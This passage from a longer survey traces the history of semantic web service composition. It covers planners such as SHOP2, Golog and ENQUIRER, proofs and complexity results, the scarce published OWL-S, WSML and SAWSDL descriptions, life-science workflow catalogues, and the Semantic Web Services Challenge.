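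Each user can add personal constraints. Marielle, the user in the paper's example, will buy a plane ticket only if the drive would take more than three hours. The Golog interpreter looks for a way to carry out the procedure that is possible and acceptable to her. McIlraith and Son also added a construct for steps whose preconditions do not yet hold. If Marielle's credit card is over its limit, the interpreter can search for extra actions that reduce the balance before booking the ticket.

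McIlraith and Son call their method a middle ground between two ways to run such a procedure. An interpreter that executes every step immediately cannot backtrack. One that plans everything in advance has to prepare a branch for each answer a query might return, which makes the search much larger. Their interpreter avoids both problems as long as the queries can run at the start and nothing inside or outside the program changes the facts it relies on. They consider this assumption reasonable for flight schedules but not for stock prices. Where it is doubtful, they suggest repeating the queries when the plan runs.

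Their system queried real websites. Because no commercial service had semantic markup, it extracted the answers from HTML pages, and the researchers wrote most of the logical descriptions by hand. The system did not make any bookings, for practical and financial reasons.

### A trip to Vienna, step by step

Suppose a traveller wants to fly to Vienna and stay in a hotel, and will pay up to 250 euros for the flight. There is a morning flight and an evening flight, each with one seat left. The travel agency's procedure asks for the fare, reserves the room and then buys the seat. In simplified notation, the planning problem looks like this:

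```
S (initial state):  room_free, budget(250)
T (task list):      BookTrip

D (domain):
  method BookTrip:     MorningTrip
  method BookTrip:     EveningTrip
  method MorningTrip:  GetFare(morning), ReserveRoom, BuySeat(morning)
  method EveningTrip:  GetFare(evening), ReserveRoom, BuySeat(evening)

  operator GetFare(f)
    call the airline and add its answer to the state
  operator ReserveRoom
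    needs:    room_free
    deletes:  room_free
    adds:     room_reserved
  operator BuySeat(f)
    needs:    seat_free(f), and a fare within the budget
    deletes:  seat_free(f)
    adds:     ticket(f)
```

`GetFare` is the only service that the planner really calls. The table shows the state after each step.

| Step | State afterwards | Plan so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `room_free`, `budget(250)` | Empty |
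| Replace `BookTrip` with `MorningTrip`, and that with its three subtasks | No change | Empty |
| Call `GetFare(morning)`, which returns 320 euros | `room_free`, `budget(250)`, `seat_free(morning)`, `fare(morning, 320)` | Empty |
| Simulate `ReserveRoom` | `room_reserved`, `budget(250)`, `seat_free(morning)`, `fare(morning, 320)` | `ReserveRoom` |
| Try `BuySeat(morning)`, find the fare too high and go back to the choice of trip | `room_free`, `budget(250)` | Empty |
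| Replace `BookTrip` with `EveningTrip`, and that with its three subtasks | No change | Empty |
| Call `GetFare(evening)`, which returns 180 euros | `room_free`, `budget(250)`, `seat_free(evening)`, `fare(evening, 180)` | Empty |
| Simulate `ReserveRoom` | `room_reserved`, `budget(250)`, `seat_free(evening)`, `fare(evening, 180)` | `ReserveRoom` |
| Simulate `BuySeat(evening)` | `room_reserved`, `budget(250)`, `fare(evening, 180)`, `ticket(evening)` | `ReserveRoom`, `BuySeat(evening)` |

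No tasks are left, so SHOP2 returns a plan of two calls. It had only simulated the room reservation when it rejected the morning flight, so the hotel never received a request. A separate program now reserves the room and buys the seat.

### What the proof covers

To prove such a plan correct, Sirin and colleagues needed an independent definition of what an OWL-S process does. They took it from *Simulation, Verification and Automated Composition of Web Services* (Narayanan and McIlraith, 2002), which translated DAML-S into the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about actions and change. Golog uses the same logic, and each composite process corresponds to a Golog program.

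The theorem is that a sequence of calls is a SHOP2 plan for the translated problem if and only if it is a legal execution of the original process in the situation calculus. This gives both soundness, since every plan SHOP2 returns is a correct composition, and completeness, since SHOP2 will find every correct composition if a user asks for all of them. The proof is by induction. It establishes the equivalence for a single atomic process, then shows that each way of combining processes preserves it.

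The theorem does not cover processes that run in parallel, because SHOP2 could not handle them, or processes whose parts may run in any order. It also caps the number of times a loop can repeat and assumes that only atomic processes have preconditions.

More importantly, the basic proof applies to a planner that has all the relevant information at the start. An earlier version of the work, *Automating DAML-S Web Services Composition Using SHOP2* by Wu, Parsia and colleagues, likewise began with services that return no outputs. To include queries, Sirin and colleagues have to assume that each query finishes and gives the same answer if repeated during planning, that no two services return the same information, and that no outsider changes the facts in the meantime. Their system keeps answers consistent by storing the first answer to each query and reusing it instead of asking again.

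The tests were similarly controlled. Web services at the time had at most a WSDL file, so the researchers wrote the OWL-S descriptions themselves, and for CVS's online pharmacy they had to write the WSDL as well. They built stand-ins for services that did not exist or that they could not sensibly call, such as one that would make a real doctor's appointment every time the program ran. SHOP2 found the best solution in every version of the family's problem, including one in which Bill and Joan had to drive on separate days. Because the people who built the planner also wrote the descriptions, the tests show that planning works when the descriptions are right, but not what happens when a provider gets one wrong.

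### A price query that holds a seat

Suppose that whenever a program asks the airline's fare service for a fare, the airline holds a seat for 20 minutes under a quote number. Only a buyer who supplies that number can have the seat. The service's OWL-S description lists the fare and the availability as outputs but doesn't mention the hold or the quote number.

Planning goes exactly as before, because the planner's state contains only what the descriptions put there. The difference appears when the plan runs.

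| Moment | Planner's state | What has really happened |
|---|---|---|
| After planning, before any booking | `room_free`, `seat_free(evening)` | The room is free, but the last seat on each flight is on hold |
| After `ReserveRoom` | `room_reserved`, `seat_free(evening)` | The hotel has reserved the room and charged the card |
| After `BuySeat(evening)` | `room_reserved`, `ticket(evening)` | The airline has refused the sale |

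The traveller has paid for a room in Vienna but has no flight. The plan has no steps for cancelling the room because it does not account for failure.

The theorem still holds. It establishes that SHOP2 and the situation calculus agree about the descriptions, and here they agree on something false. In the logic, the description produces this rule:

```
seat_free(f) is true after an action
  if and only if
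seat_free(f) was true before it, and the action was not BuySeat(f)
```

This rule implies that the seat is still free after a fare query. The correct rule would also exclude `GetFare(f)`, and we could then prove that `BuySeat(evening)` cannot succeed. Narayanan and McIlraith's tools have the same limitation. They can verify that a composition never debits a card twice in one transaction, but only if the descriptions mention every debit.

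Declaring the hold in the description of `GetFare` would have prevented the failure, but the translator would then have rejected the service for having both an output and an effect. Sirin and colleagues recognised the need for such services. They suggested that the planner produce a conditional plan, with a branch for each possible answer, instead of calling these services during planning.

McIlraith and Son's precaution of repeating the queries before booking would also have helped. A second fare query would have shown, before the hotel charged the card, that no seat was available. However, if the flight had several seats left, that query would have put a second one on hold.

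### The frame and ramification problems

The seat hold causes trouble because of a standard solution to the frame problem, which is how to state what an action leaves unchanged. According to its description, `ReserveRoom` makes the room reserved. That alone does not imply that the evening flight still has a seat or that the traveller's budget is still 250 euros. A programmer could write a separate statement for every fact that each action leaves unchanged, but 100 services and 1,000 facts could require nearly 100,000 statements.

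SHOP2 avoids this by keeping every fact that an operator does not delete. Narayanan and McIlraith get the same result in logic by assuming that the descriptions list all and only the actions that change a given fact, which they call a causal completeness assumption. A planner could hardly function without something like this, but as a result it treats any effect the provider leaves out as one that does not occur.

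The ramification problem concerns changes that follow indirectly from an action's stated effects. Ontologies make it worse because they contain rules that link facts. For example, an ontology may define "is a guest of" and "has as a guest" as inverses, so that either fact implies the other. Suppose a cancellation service's stated effect is that the traveller is no longer a guest of the hotel. If the planner deletes that the traveller is a guest of the hotel but keeps "the hotel has the traveller as a guest", a reasoning program will derive the deleted fact again, undoing the cancellation in the planner's state.

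Sirin and colleagues met this problem when they connected SHOP2 to Pellet, a reasoning program for OWL. SHOP2's own inference could not express everything in OWL, and it treats any fact missing from its state as false, while OWL treats it as unknown. In the combined system, they accepted only descriptions whose effects did not mention facts that could be inferred from other facts. The family's example met this restriction, but a provider who used a richer ontology could easily break it, even if every statement in the description was true.

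In a doctoral thesis that proposes another specification language for services, Baryannis argues that research on services had largely ignored these problems. As a result, developers could not be sure a composition was correct, or explain why it had produced an unexpected result.

### Planning while waiting for answers

A remote service may take much longer to respond than the planner takes to compute its next step, or never respond. SHOP2 waited for each reply before continuing. *Information Gathering During Planning for Web Service Composition* (Kuter, Sirin and colleagues, 2005) extended SHOP2 into ENQUIRER, which sends a query and works on other possible plans while it waits.

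ENQUIRER keeps a list of unfinished plans, each with its own version of the state. When an answer arrives, ENQUIRER adds the new facts to every plan that has not already changed those facts. If a plan already includes booking the ten o'clock appointment, a late reply that ten o'clock is free does not make it available again in that plan.

Kuter and colleagues assume that the information does not change during planning, except through the planner's own simulated actions. They define an information-providing service as one that reports on the initial state and does not change the world. The airline's fare service meets this definition only in its description. It would cause more trouble for ENQUIRER than for SHOP2, because a planner that queries many flights in parallel would hold seats for trips it never books.

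The researchers also consider services that contradict each other, such as two that disagree on whether a hospital appointment is free. They rank the services by how much the user trusts them and, when two conflict, reject the information from the lower-ranked one. They mention reputation systems as a possible source for the ranks but don't go into detail.

The first experiment tested how much information the planner needs. It used 100 random problems in which a company has to deliver packages by coordinating its local branches, and varied the share of facts about the initial state that the planner could obtain, from none to all. The success rate rose with that share, and ENQUIRER solved every problem once it could obtain 60% of these facts.

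A probability model in the same paper helps explain how the planner can succeed despite missing facts. Let *p* be the chance that a fact is true and *q* the chance that the planner can find out. A method with *k* preconditions is then usable with probability (*pq*)^*k*. If *p* is 0.9, *q* is 0.6 and *k* is 2, this is about 29%. But if a task has three such methods, the chance that at least one is usable is about 64%, because 1 − 0.71³ ≈ 0.64. The full model also counts failures further down the hierarchy. So the 60% result probably depends on how many alternative methods the delivery problems had, and a task with only one workable method would need more complete information.

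The second experiment compared four strategies for handling unanswered queries on 11 versions of the family's appointment problem. A simulator returned each answer after a random delay of up to one second. The strategy that stopped and waited for every answer was the slowest on most problems, but its plans best matched the user's preferences because it always tried the preferred methods first. The strategy that returned to the most recent query with an answer was usually the fastest, but it tended to produce less desirable plans, which could mean an extra drive for Bill and Joan.

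### How hard composition can get

Both SHOP2 and ENQUIRER need a person to write their recipes. Several researchers have studied how hard the problem is when a program must work out the coordination itself, and when the services have internal states that determine which requests they will accept. For example, a hotel service might accept a payment only after a reservation.

In *A lower bound on web services composition*, Muscholl and Walukiewicz model each service as a finite state machine, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it handles requests. The goal, which is the service the client wants, is also modeled as a machine. The task is to decide whether a coordinator could pass every request to one of the existing services without getting stuck.

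They prove that this problem is EXPTIME-complete, which means that any algorithm for it needs exponential time in the worst case. *Automatic Composition of e-Services* had already given an exponential-time algorithm for services of this kind. The problem is hard because there are so many joint states. Twenty services with five states each have 5²⁰ joint states, or about 95 trillion. The coordinator also has to look ahead, since giving a request to one hotel service may leave it unable to handle a later one. If only one service can handle each kind of request, the coordinator has no choices to make, and Muscholl and Walukiewicz show that the problem can then be solved in polynomial time.

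Other models give different results. Narayanan and McIlraith found that deciding whether DAML-S services can reach a goal is PSPACE-complete, and NP-complete if the descriptions contain no loops. No fast general algorithm is known for either case. *On the computational complexity of behavioral description-based web service composition* (2011) shows that the problem becomes harder when the coordinator cannot fully observe the states of the services. It rises from PSPACE-complete to EXPSPACE-complete for deterministic services, and from EXPTIME-complete to doubly exponential time for nondeterministic ones. The harder cases are also more realistic because, as Srivastava and Koehler point out, business partners hide their internal processes behind their interfaces and may change them at any time.

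These are worst-case results, and they probably contributed little to the low adoption of semantic web services. McIlraith and Son expected most compositions to be short, even with many services to choose from, and the compositions in Fan and Kambhampati's survey were short. When Sirin and colleagues added Pellet to their planner, the planner still spent most of its time waiting for remote services to reply.

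### The missing goals

Srivastava and Koehler raised a more practical objection, that businesses seldom write down their goals. The explicit goal of a travel reservation process might be to organise the trip perfectly, but no planner can test for that. The process actually creates the right travel documents in a database. Companies express their broader aims in tools such as balanced scorecards, which are separate from service descriptions.

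They also denied that the Golog system was a true planner. A person writes the travel procedure, much as an engineer writes a BPEL flow, and the software only fills in the details and chooses among the branches. Classical planning did not seem to fit either, because it assumes that every object exists at the start. A travel agency creates new objects, such as a separate request for each hotel, and does not know in advance how many it will need.

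The planning researchers' best reply is that their systems do not need a goal in the classical sense. McIlraith and Son had already noted in 2002 that some composition tasks have no goal state and consist of loosely connected aims or constraints. In their system, a generic procedure takes the place of the goal, as the task list does in SHOP2 and ENQUIRER. Sohrabi, Prokoshyna and McIlraith (2009) described such procedures as specifying what the composition must do, and the user's preferences as softer requirements that the software satisfies as well as it can.

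This answers the complaint about goals well, since a company is more likely to have a travel procedure than a logical formula for a successful trip. It does not answer the complaint about manual work. McIlraith and Son's search for extra actions, as with the overdrawn credit card, is real planning, but it only fills gaps in a procedure that someone has already written. Unlike a fixed flow, the planners check an entire sequence of bookings against the user's constraints before making the first one. But they cannot use a kind of service that the procedure's author did not think of. Sirin and colleagues imagined a planner that would search a repository for new ways to carry out a task, but theirs used a fixed set. Even if a night train to Vienna had a perfect OWL-S description, SHOP2 would not include it in a plan until somebody added trains to the travel procedure.

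## The search for published semantic descriptions

Sirin and colleagues tested their planner on descriptions they had written themselves. An agent that deals with unfamiliar airlines and hotels needs descriptions that other people have put on the web. *Deployed Semantic Services for the Common User of the Web* describes how Klusch and Zhing set out in 2007 to count such descriptions with Sousuo, a search engine they had built for the purpose.

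### The count

Sousuo searched for descriptions in four formats: OWL-S, WSML (the language for writing WSMO descriptions), SAWSDL, and WSDL-S, the proposal that SAWSDL grew out of. It sent queries to Google, A9 and Swoogle, which specialised in semantic web documents. Its own crawler followed about 11.2 million links outward from the descriptions it already had. Sousuo also searched for files that used the same ontologies as known descriptions, and it scanned research papers in the Citeseer archive for links. Public software libraries for each format then checked whether the files were valid. Klusch and Zhing ran the search for 24 hours every two weeks from January to July 2007, and again in November and early 2008.

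The search found 1,439 valid descriptions, but 1,374 of these belonged to two test collections, which researchers use to compare matching programs. Only 65, or about 4.5%, came from elsewhere. At the time, Swoogle indexed more than half a million files in RDF, the semantic web's basic format for data. Many people were therefore publishing data for programs to reason over, but hardly anyone was publishing semantic descriptions of services.

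Travel was the largest category, with about 11 of the 65 descriptions (17%). About five were at .com addresses, and none came from outside the United States and Europe. Sousuo did not check whether a description led to a working service, so a program may not have been able to call even the services described.

The true number was probably higher. Search engine queries found 35 descriptions and the crawler found 29, but only six were found by both. If the two methods had been independent, this overlap would imply a total of about 170 (35 × 29 ÷ 6). But the crawler started from descriptions Sousuo already had, so the methods were not independent and the estimate is rough at best. Even several times that many would be very few for the whole web.

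Klusch and Zhing accept that companies and research projects may have kept many more descriptions in private repositories, but note that nobody had evidence either way. A few university groups in Asia and the Pacific told them that any descriptions there would be in project repositories closed to the public. Outside agents could not have used such descriptions, even if they helped the people who wrote them.

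Sousuo also missed at least one public set of descriptions because of the format they were written in. Goderis (2006), a doctoral student at the University of Manchester, offered around 250 descriptions of life-science services for anyone to download in a message to Klusch on a W3C mailing list. A curator at Manchester had written them in Feta, a simpler model that was not among Sousuo's four formats. The project had described nearly four times as many services as Sousuo found outside the test collections.

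### Writing in OWL-S and WSML

Many researchers knew these languages, but even specialists found them hard to use. Balzer, Liebig and Wagner (2004) describe in *Pitfalls of OWL-S* how they built a program that arranges hotel stays. Two of them worked on artificial intelligence at the University of Ulm, and the third at a European laboratory of the Japanese phone company DoCoMo. To combine OWL-S 1.0 with UDDI, WSDL and SOAP, they had to work around faults in OWL-S.

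Balzer and colleagues had trouble with the validity of OWL-S documents, with matching profiles to requests and with executing processes. To book a room, a program has to read the hotel's description, decide that the hotel fits the request and then make the right calls in the right order. They concluded that the faults severely limited how much of this work a program could do by itself. They supported the aims of OWL-S and hoped to improve it, so a hotel's own programmer, who had other work to do and no background in logic, would probably have given up sooner.

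WSML had similar problems, which were still unsolved in 2016, when Sharifi and Bayram reviewed the language and the framework behind it in *A critical evaluation of Web Service Modeling Ontology*. WSML comes in five variants based on different kinds of logic, and a provider has to choose one before writing anything. The most powerful variant has no agreed semantics, so two programs could read the same description differently. Two variants lack a proper syntax for part of their logic.

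A more serious fault is that WSMO lets a provider state preconditions and effects for a service as a whole, but not for each operation inside it. The program that runs the service calls an operation as soon as it has data of the right kinds for the parameters. Suppose a hotel has one operation that holds a room for a day and another that books it, and both take a name, a date and a card number. The program can't determine from the description which to call, so a traveller who wanted to hold a room might pay for one. Even if the hotel's description matches the traveller's goal perfectly, nobody can prove that running the service will reach that goal. OWL-S attaches conditions to each atomic process, and Sirin and colleagues' proof depended on this.

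Sharifi and Bayram found other gaps that a travel service would soon run into. The program stops when none of its rules apply, whether or not it has reached the user's goal. WSML has no way to report an error, such as a declined card. Each service can have only one capability, although a real service may do different things with different inputs. Providers also cannot adapt a general description to their own case, so each has to start from scratch. Sharifi and Bayram suggest a public hierarchy of standard descriptions, which would let a hotel declare that its service implements the one for room reservations.

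They searched the literature and found no significant industrial application of WSML, which they blame on its complexity, its unfinished state and the lack of tools. Their review is limited evidence for this explanation, because they did not measure how long a description takes to write or watch other developers try, and they were planning a language of their own. But their account fits the Sousuo count, in which there were fewer WSML descriptions than WSDL-S and SAWSDL descriptions combined.

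### Who pays and who benefits

Better languages and tools would have made descriptions easier to write, but providers also need to gain something from writing them. A description in formal logic is useful only to people whose agents can read it, and people have little reason to use such an agent until it can handle most of the services they want. The problem is worse for composition, because an agent can't arrange a trip if any one of the services involved lacks a description.

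Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 travel services and that 100,000 travellers would let an agent arrange a trip. Each trip needs three specific services, such as a flight, a hotel and a museum, and the agent can arrange it only if all three have descriptions. Each service earns 20 euros per trip. An average service is part of 300 trips (100,000 × 3 ÷ 1,000), so it can earn at most 6,000 euros from agents. If a share *s* of the other services have descriptions, the chance that both of its partners in a given trip have them is about *s*². A provider who writes a description can expect to earn 6,000 × *s*² euros.

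| Share of other services with descriptions | Income from agents | Result if a description costs €3,000 | Result if a description costs €600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €0.60 | −€2,999 | −€599 |
| 10% | €60 | −€2,940 | −€540 |
| 30% | €540 | −€2,460 | −€60 |
| 50% | €1,500 | −€1,500 | +€900 |
| 80% | €3,840 | +€840 | +€3,240 |
| 100% | €6,000 | +€3,000 | +€5,400 |

If every provider paid 3,000 euros for a description, each would end up 3,000 euros better off. But a description at that price pays for itself only once about 71% of the other services have one. Cutting the price to 600 euros lowers this threshold to about 32%. The first provider still earns nothing at any price, because the agent cannot complete a single trip.

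Real providers are less uniform. A large airline might attract agents on its own, and a simple lookup needs no partners. Still, the real web was probably near the top of the table. In December 2007, a run of Sousuo found 67 semantic descriptions outside the test collections and 600 valid WSDL files, or about one description for every nine files.

Polleres and colleagues describe the same trap. One way out is to make descriptions much easier to write, and SAWSDL was the main attempt at this. Another is to have someone other than the provider write them, which life scientists tried.

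### SAWSDL

Amit Sheth, a computer scientist at the University of Georgia, was the best-known advocate of lighter annotation. With Akkiraju and other researchers at IBM and Georgia, he proposed WSDL-S to W3C in 2005. They argued that because companies already had WSDL files, tools that handled them and programmers who understood them, they should add semantic annotations to those files gradually. A company could also point to an existing model of its business, even one in UML, a common notation for software design, instead of learning OWL.

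WSDL-S still had places for preconditions and effects, but SAWSDL kept little more than the pointers to an ontology. The hotel's reservation service might use them like this:

```xml
<xs:element name="checkInDate" type="xs:date"
            sawsdl:modelReference="travel#ArrivalDate"/>

<operation name="opMakeReservation"
           sawsdl:modelReference="travel#HotelReservation">
```

A program that uses the travel ontology can now identify `opMakeReservation` as the operation that reserves a hotel room, even if the hotel renames it `op17`. Two other attributes can point to scripts that convert the hotel's messages into the ontology's terms and back, which would resolve mismatched date formats. The annotations take minutes to add once a suitable ontology exists. However, they don't indicate that the call will charge the traveller's card, and another hotel may point to a different ontology,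 which somebody would have to reconcile with this one.

Klusch and Zhing judged software support for SAWSDL to be negligible. They knew of only two tools, one of them internal to a project. Their search ended about six months after W3C adopted the standard, which was too early to judge it. A bigger problem was that SAWSDL annotates WSDL files, and developers were moving to web APIs that had none. Missier, Wolstencroft and colleagues note in *Functional units* (2010) that the established annotation models therefore did not apply to such APIs at all. Sheth and two colleagues had by then proposed SA-REST, which puts similar pointers into the web pages that document an API. The WSMO researchers also produced a lighter version of their framework, WSMO-Lite, which Sharifi and Bayram credit with fixing the gaps in conditions and error handling. Neither SA-REST nor WSMO-Lite spread much beyond research.

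### What web APIs left out

Web APIs succeeded with far less description than even SAWSDL required. In February 2010, for *Investigating Web APIs on the World Wide Web* (2010), Maleshkova, Pedrinaci and Domingue read the documentation of 222 APIs from ProgrammableWeb, then the largest directory of its kind. This took about three weeks because every provider organised its pages differently. Domingue had co-written the WSMO submission, and the three hoped to learn what automation would have to cope with.

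| Detail | Share of the 222 APIs that give it |
|---|---|
| Address to call | 96% |
| Example request | 84% |
| Example response | 75% |
| HTTP method | 60% |
| Error messages | 53% |
| Data types of the parameters | 27.5% |

A programmer can copy an example request and adjust it, so examples are the easiest useful thing for a provider to offer a person. Data types and error messages matter more to a program, and providers often left them out. Most of the documentation consisted of web pages in plain language, which no program of the time could follow. None of the APIs used WSDL, which is unsurprising because the sample covered only what the directory listed as REST APIs. But none used WADL either, a description language that Sun Microsystems had designed for REST APIs.

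Some of the missing details were about side effects. By convention, a program uses HTTP's GET method to read data and other methods to change it, so the method works a little like WSDL's "safe" flag. About 20% of the APIs broke this convention. For example, Box.net, a file storage company, let callers add items with GET. Maleshkova and colleagues warn that an ordinary web crawler, which uses GET to read pages, could accidentally change or delete data on such a service.

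The incomplete documentation does not seem to have stopped developers. They used the 222 APIs in 1,350 mashups, which are web applications that combine several services, such as photos from one site and maps from another. APIs that stated their data types did not appear in more mashups than those that did not, and Maleshkova and colleagues conclude that underspecification had no effect on reuse. This conclusion goes slightly beyond their data, because 136 of the APIs appeared in no mashups while the photo site Flickr appeared in 506, so demand for the content probably outweighed any effect of the documentation. The survey shows that programmers could fill the gaps by trial and error.

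This also explains how web APIs avoided the incentive problem. Documentation for people is useful as soon as one developer reads it, whatever other providers do. But someone had to read the pages and write new code for every combination of APIs. More than 80% of the APIs also required some form of authentication, usually a key that a developer had to sign up for, so an agent could not have called most of them immediately after finding them.

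### Curators in the life sciences

Biologists were better placed than travel companies because large public institutes, such as the European Bioinformatics Institute (EBI), offered free services for searching databases and comparing genetic sequences. Most of these services required no login. Biologists often needed to use several in a row, and from the 2000s many did so with Taverna, a program from the myGrid project at Manchester.

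In Taverna, a scientist drags services onto a diagram and connects the output of one to the input of the next, creating a workflow that other scientists can run or adapt. *The Taverna workflow suite* (Wolstencroft, Haines and colleagues, 2013) describes one that takes a protein sequence, searches a database for similar sequences, aligns them and draws a tree of how they are related. Almost every workflow needs small conversion steps, known as shims, because the services come from different providers and their formats don't match. People therefore did both the composition and the mediation. They could experiment freely because repeating a database search doesn't trigger a payment.

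Taverna was popular for research software. In February 2012, *myExperiment 2.0* (Soiland-Reyes, 2012) put its downloads at about 85,000. myExperiment, a website for sharing workflows from Taverna and similar systems, had about 5,000 registered users and 2,200 workflows.

To help these scientists find services, Manchester employed a curator, Franck Tanoh, who wrote the 250 descriptions that Goderis offered to Klusch. In 2009 the group launched BioCatalogue, a public registry for the life sciences. Anyone could register a service or add to its description bit by bit, software constantly monitored whether the services still worked, and expert curators oversaw the quality of the entries (Bhagat, Tanoh and colleagues, 2010, *BioCatalogue*). UDDI's public registry had offered neither monitoring nor curation. By 2013, BioCatalogue and a sister catalogue for biodiversity together held more than 2,300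 sets of services.

The curators spared providers the work of describing their services, but they could not keep up. In 2006, Tanoh's 250 services were 7% of the roughly 3,500 available in Taverna. By March 2010, BioCatalogue had registered more than 1,600, under half the Taverna figure, and *Mining semantic networks of bioinformatics e-resources from the literature* attributes the lag to slow manual curation. A 2007 message to the developers of BioMOBY, another collection of life-science services, compared expert curation with tagging by providers and users. According to *BioMOBY and myGrid*, curation was expensive and covered few services, while tagging covered many but could produce a large amount of poor metadata.

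Curation took so long partly because a service's operations often don't match the tasks scientists want to do. Missier and colleagues, who included Tanoh, give the example of BLAST, a family of programs that compare a genetic sequence with a database. A Japanese database offers all of them through a single operation, `searchSimple`. Depending on its inputs, this operation does five different tasks, such as comparing a protein with other proteins or DNA with other DNA. Other combinations of inputs are invalid, and the curator has to work out which. At the EBI, by contrast, one protein analysis takes three separate operations to submit the job, check whether it has finished and fetch the results.

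OWL-S, WSMO and SAWSDL all attach meaning either to single operations or to the service as a whole. Missier and colleagues, who wrote service descriptions for a living, argued that descriptions should cover tasks because scientists search for tasks. This practical objection applied even to descriptions that were complete and correct. They proposed extracting task descriptions partly automatically from workflows that users had already built.

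### Why shared workflows stopped working

A workflow still depends on its services after its author stops working on it. *Why workflows break* (Zhao, Gomez-perez and colleagues, 2012) studied how Taverna workflows decay. *Using a suite of ontologies for preserving workflow-centric research objects* (Belhajjame, Zhao and colleagues, 2015), by several of the same researchers, reports that the study examined 92 workflows from myExperiment and that nearly 80% had failed, meaning that a scientist who downloaded them either could not understand them or could not run them.

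Changes in outside resources, such as web services that had disappeared, accounted for half of the decay. Another 15% of the 92 workflows could not run because their authors had supplied no example data, and even a written explanation of the inputs rarely made clear what values to enter. Others lacked documentation or needed software that the scientist had to install first. The 80% figure therefore includes workflows that nobody but the author could ever have used, as well as those that worked and later broke.

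The Japanese gene database KEGG caused many of the failures when it replaced its SOAP services with a web API, which broke a large number of workflows on myExperiment. Two years before Zhao and colleagues' study, Missier and colleagues had praised the clean design of KEGG's services, in which each of some 70 operations did one job and was named for it. These good descriptions made the services easy to use but couldn't keep the workflows running after KEGG withdrew the services.

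In principle, formal descriptions could have helped most here. Many life-science services do the same job, so a program with a description of what a broken step did could have looked for a replacement. Belhajjame and colleagues list semantic descriptions among the possible remedies. They also list records of earlier runs, which a scientist could use to recover intermediate results and continue from the point of failure. Both of these remedies require the author to supply more information with the workflow, and the authors in the study had often not supplied even an example input.

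Providers had weak reasons to keep their services stable. *Persistence and Availability of Web Services in Computational Biology* (Schultheiss, Münch and colleagues, 2011) checked 927 services that had appeared in a leading journal's annual web server issues between 2003 and 2009. It confirmed that 45% worked, while 13% no longer worked as expected and 9% were unavailable. The rest could not be tested, for example because they came without sample data. Of the 274 service authors who replied to a survey, 78% said that only students and researchers without permanent posts had developed their service. These developers earn credit for publishing a service but usually leave before it needs repair.

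A 2007 blog post, *mass market scholarly communication*, proposed rewarding upkeep directly. It argued that science needed an equivalent of web advertising, so that a service that was often down or changed without warning would quickly lose income. The catalogues tried a milder incentive. *BioVeL* describes how the biodiversity catalogue gave services badges for the quality of their descriptions, tested their availability daily and published the results, in the hope that providers would want to look good.

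BioCatalogue has since closed, as eScience Lab's *BioCatalogue* page records. A European successor divided the work of curation among many institutions, and *Tools and data services registry* reports that it held 1,785 resources by November 2015. Taverna's developers have also stopped maintaining it, and newer systems such as Snakemake and Nextflow have displaced it, according to *Automatic Reproduction of Workflows in the Snakemake Workflow Catalog and nf-core Registries* (Grayson, Marinov and colleagues, 2023). Workflows in these newer systems often package the software for each step in a container, so that scientists can run it on their own machines instead of calling somebody else's service. This protects a sequence analysis if a provider withdraws an interface, but a travel program still has to call the airline's live service to buy a seat.

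## The Semantic Web Services Challenge, 2006 to 2008

Researchers working on semantic services could usually choose their own test problems and adjust the services when something did not fit. In 2006, Charles Petrie of Stanford University and researchers at the Digital Enterprise Research Institute (DERI) in Innsbruck started the Semantic Web Services Challenge, which tested teams' programs on services that the teams could not change. The organisers put the services online and described them in WSDL and plain English, and teams could write whatever semantic descriptions they liked.

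The main rule was "No Participation without Invocation". A team's program had to exchange correct messages with the running services, and everyone at the workshop then inspected its code. In *Semantic Web Services Challenge* (2009), Petrie treats it as a hypothesis that software based on logical descriptions is easier to maintain than ordinary code. The organisers therefore admitted teams that used no semantics. They measured how much work a team had to do when a task changed, not how fast its program ran. They named no winner, although ERCIM News' *2006 Semantic Web Services Challenge* reported that a team from Milan had won.

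James Hendler, who co-wrote the 2001 *Scientific American* article, admits in the book's foreword that he avoided discussing semantic web services in talks for two years because people kept asking what state the field was in and he had no good answer.

### An order from Blue to Moon

The organisers thought the travel agency and bookshop examples in academic papers were too simple, so they based their main task on a purchase between two fictional companies. The buyer, Blue, sends its orders in a format from RosettaNet, an industry consortium that sets standards for electronic trade. The seller, Moon, keeps customer records in one older system and orders in another, and neither can read a RosettaNet message. Each team had to build a mediator, a program that translates messages between the two companies.

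RosettaNet puts the whole order in one message, while Moon's systems expect a series of calls. For an order with two items, the exchange looks roughly like this:

```
Blue sends one message      The mediator calls Moon
----------------------      -----------------------
purchase order              searchCustomer   (customer system)
  buyer: Blue               createNewOrder   (order system)
  item 1                    addLineItem      (item 1)
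  item 2                    addLineItem      (item 2)
                            closeOrder
```

The mediator first acknowledges the order. It then looks up Blue's record to check that Moon does business with Blue, opens an order, adds the items one by one and closes it. Moon's order system replies with the items it can deliver. The mediator combines the replies into a single confirmation, which it must send to Blue within five minutes of receiving the order.

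The organisers distinguished data mediation, which converts the contents of messages, from process mediation, which reconciles the order in which each side sends them.

Teams that solved the basic task received variations of it. *SWS Challenge* (Petrie, Lausen and Zaremba, 2007) describes two from the first year. In level 1a, the message format changed. In level 1b, an order could contain several items, so the mediator had to repeat a step.

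A later version added Moon's production system. If an item was out of stock, the mediator had to ask when Moon could make it and at what price, and order it only if the date and price met the terms in Blue's original message. In another task, Blue's accounting system rejected large payments unless a manager had approved them, so the program had to ask the most junior manager with enough authority and, if that person refused, ask the next.

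### What RosettaNet left open

The RosettaNet specification seemed complete when the organisers first read it, but not once they began to implement it. In a companion paper on the lessons of the first year, also called *SWS Challenge* (2007), Petrie, Margaria and colleagues report that RosettaNet sometimes defined the same field differently in two messages, even within the same purchasing process. Other fields allowed several interpretations, so two teams might use them differently. An address could appear both on the whole order and on a single item, which caused confusion about which to use.

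Suppose an order gives an address in Vienna for the whole order and one in Graz for a single item. A mediator that reads only the order's address will produce valid messages but send everything to Vienna. The organisers' later description of the task states in English that the item's address takes precedence. A program could not have worked this out from a schema that only allows both fields. An ontology would have helped if somebody had put the rule into it, but the trading partners would first have had to notice that they understood the addresses differently.

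RosettaNet's process definitions were also ambiguous because they were UML diagrams without formal semantics. The messages were huge, and even a confirmation had to repeat the entire order, including its empty fields. Petrie blames the industry practice of writing standards by combining the interests of many stakeholders. The complex messages also exposed bugs in Axis2, the software that ran the test services, and these bugs took up much of the organisers' time.

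No team had to reconcile two ontologies, although WSMO included a kind of mediator for this purpose. To set such a task, the organisers would have needed to write the ontologies in a particular language, and they did not want to force one on the teams. Petrie also doubted that industry would need such mediation soon, and expected companies to combine services mostly within homogeneous environments.

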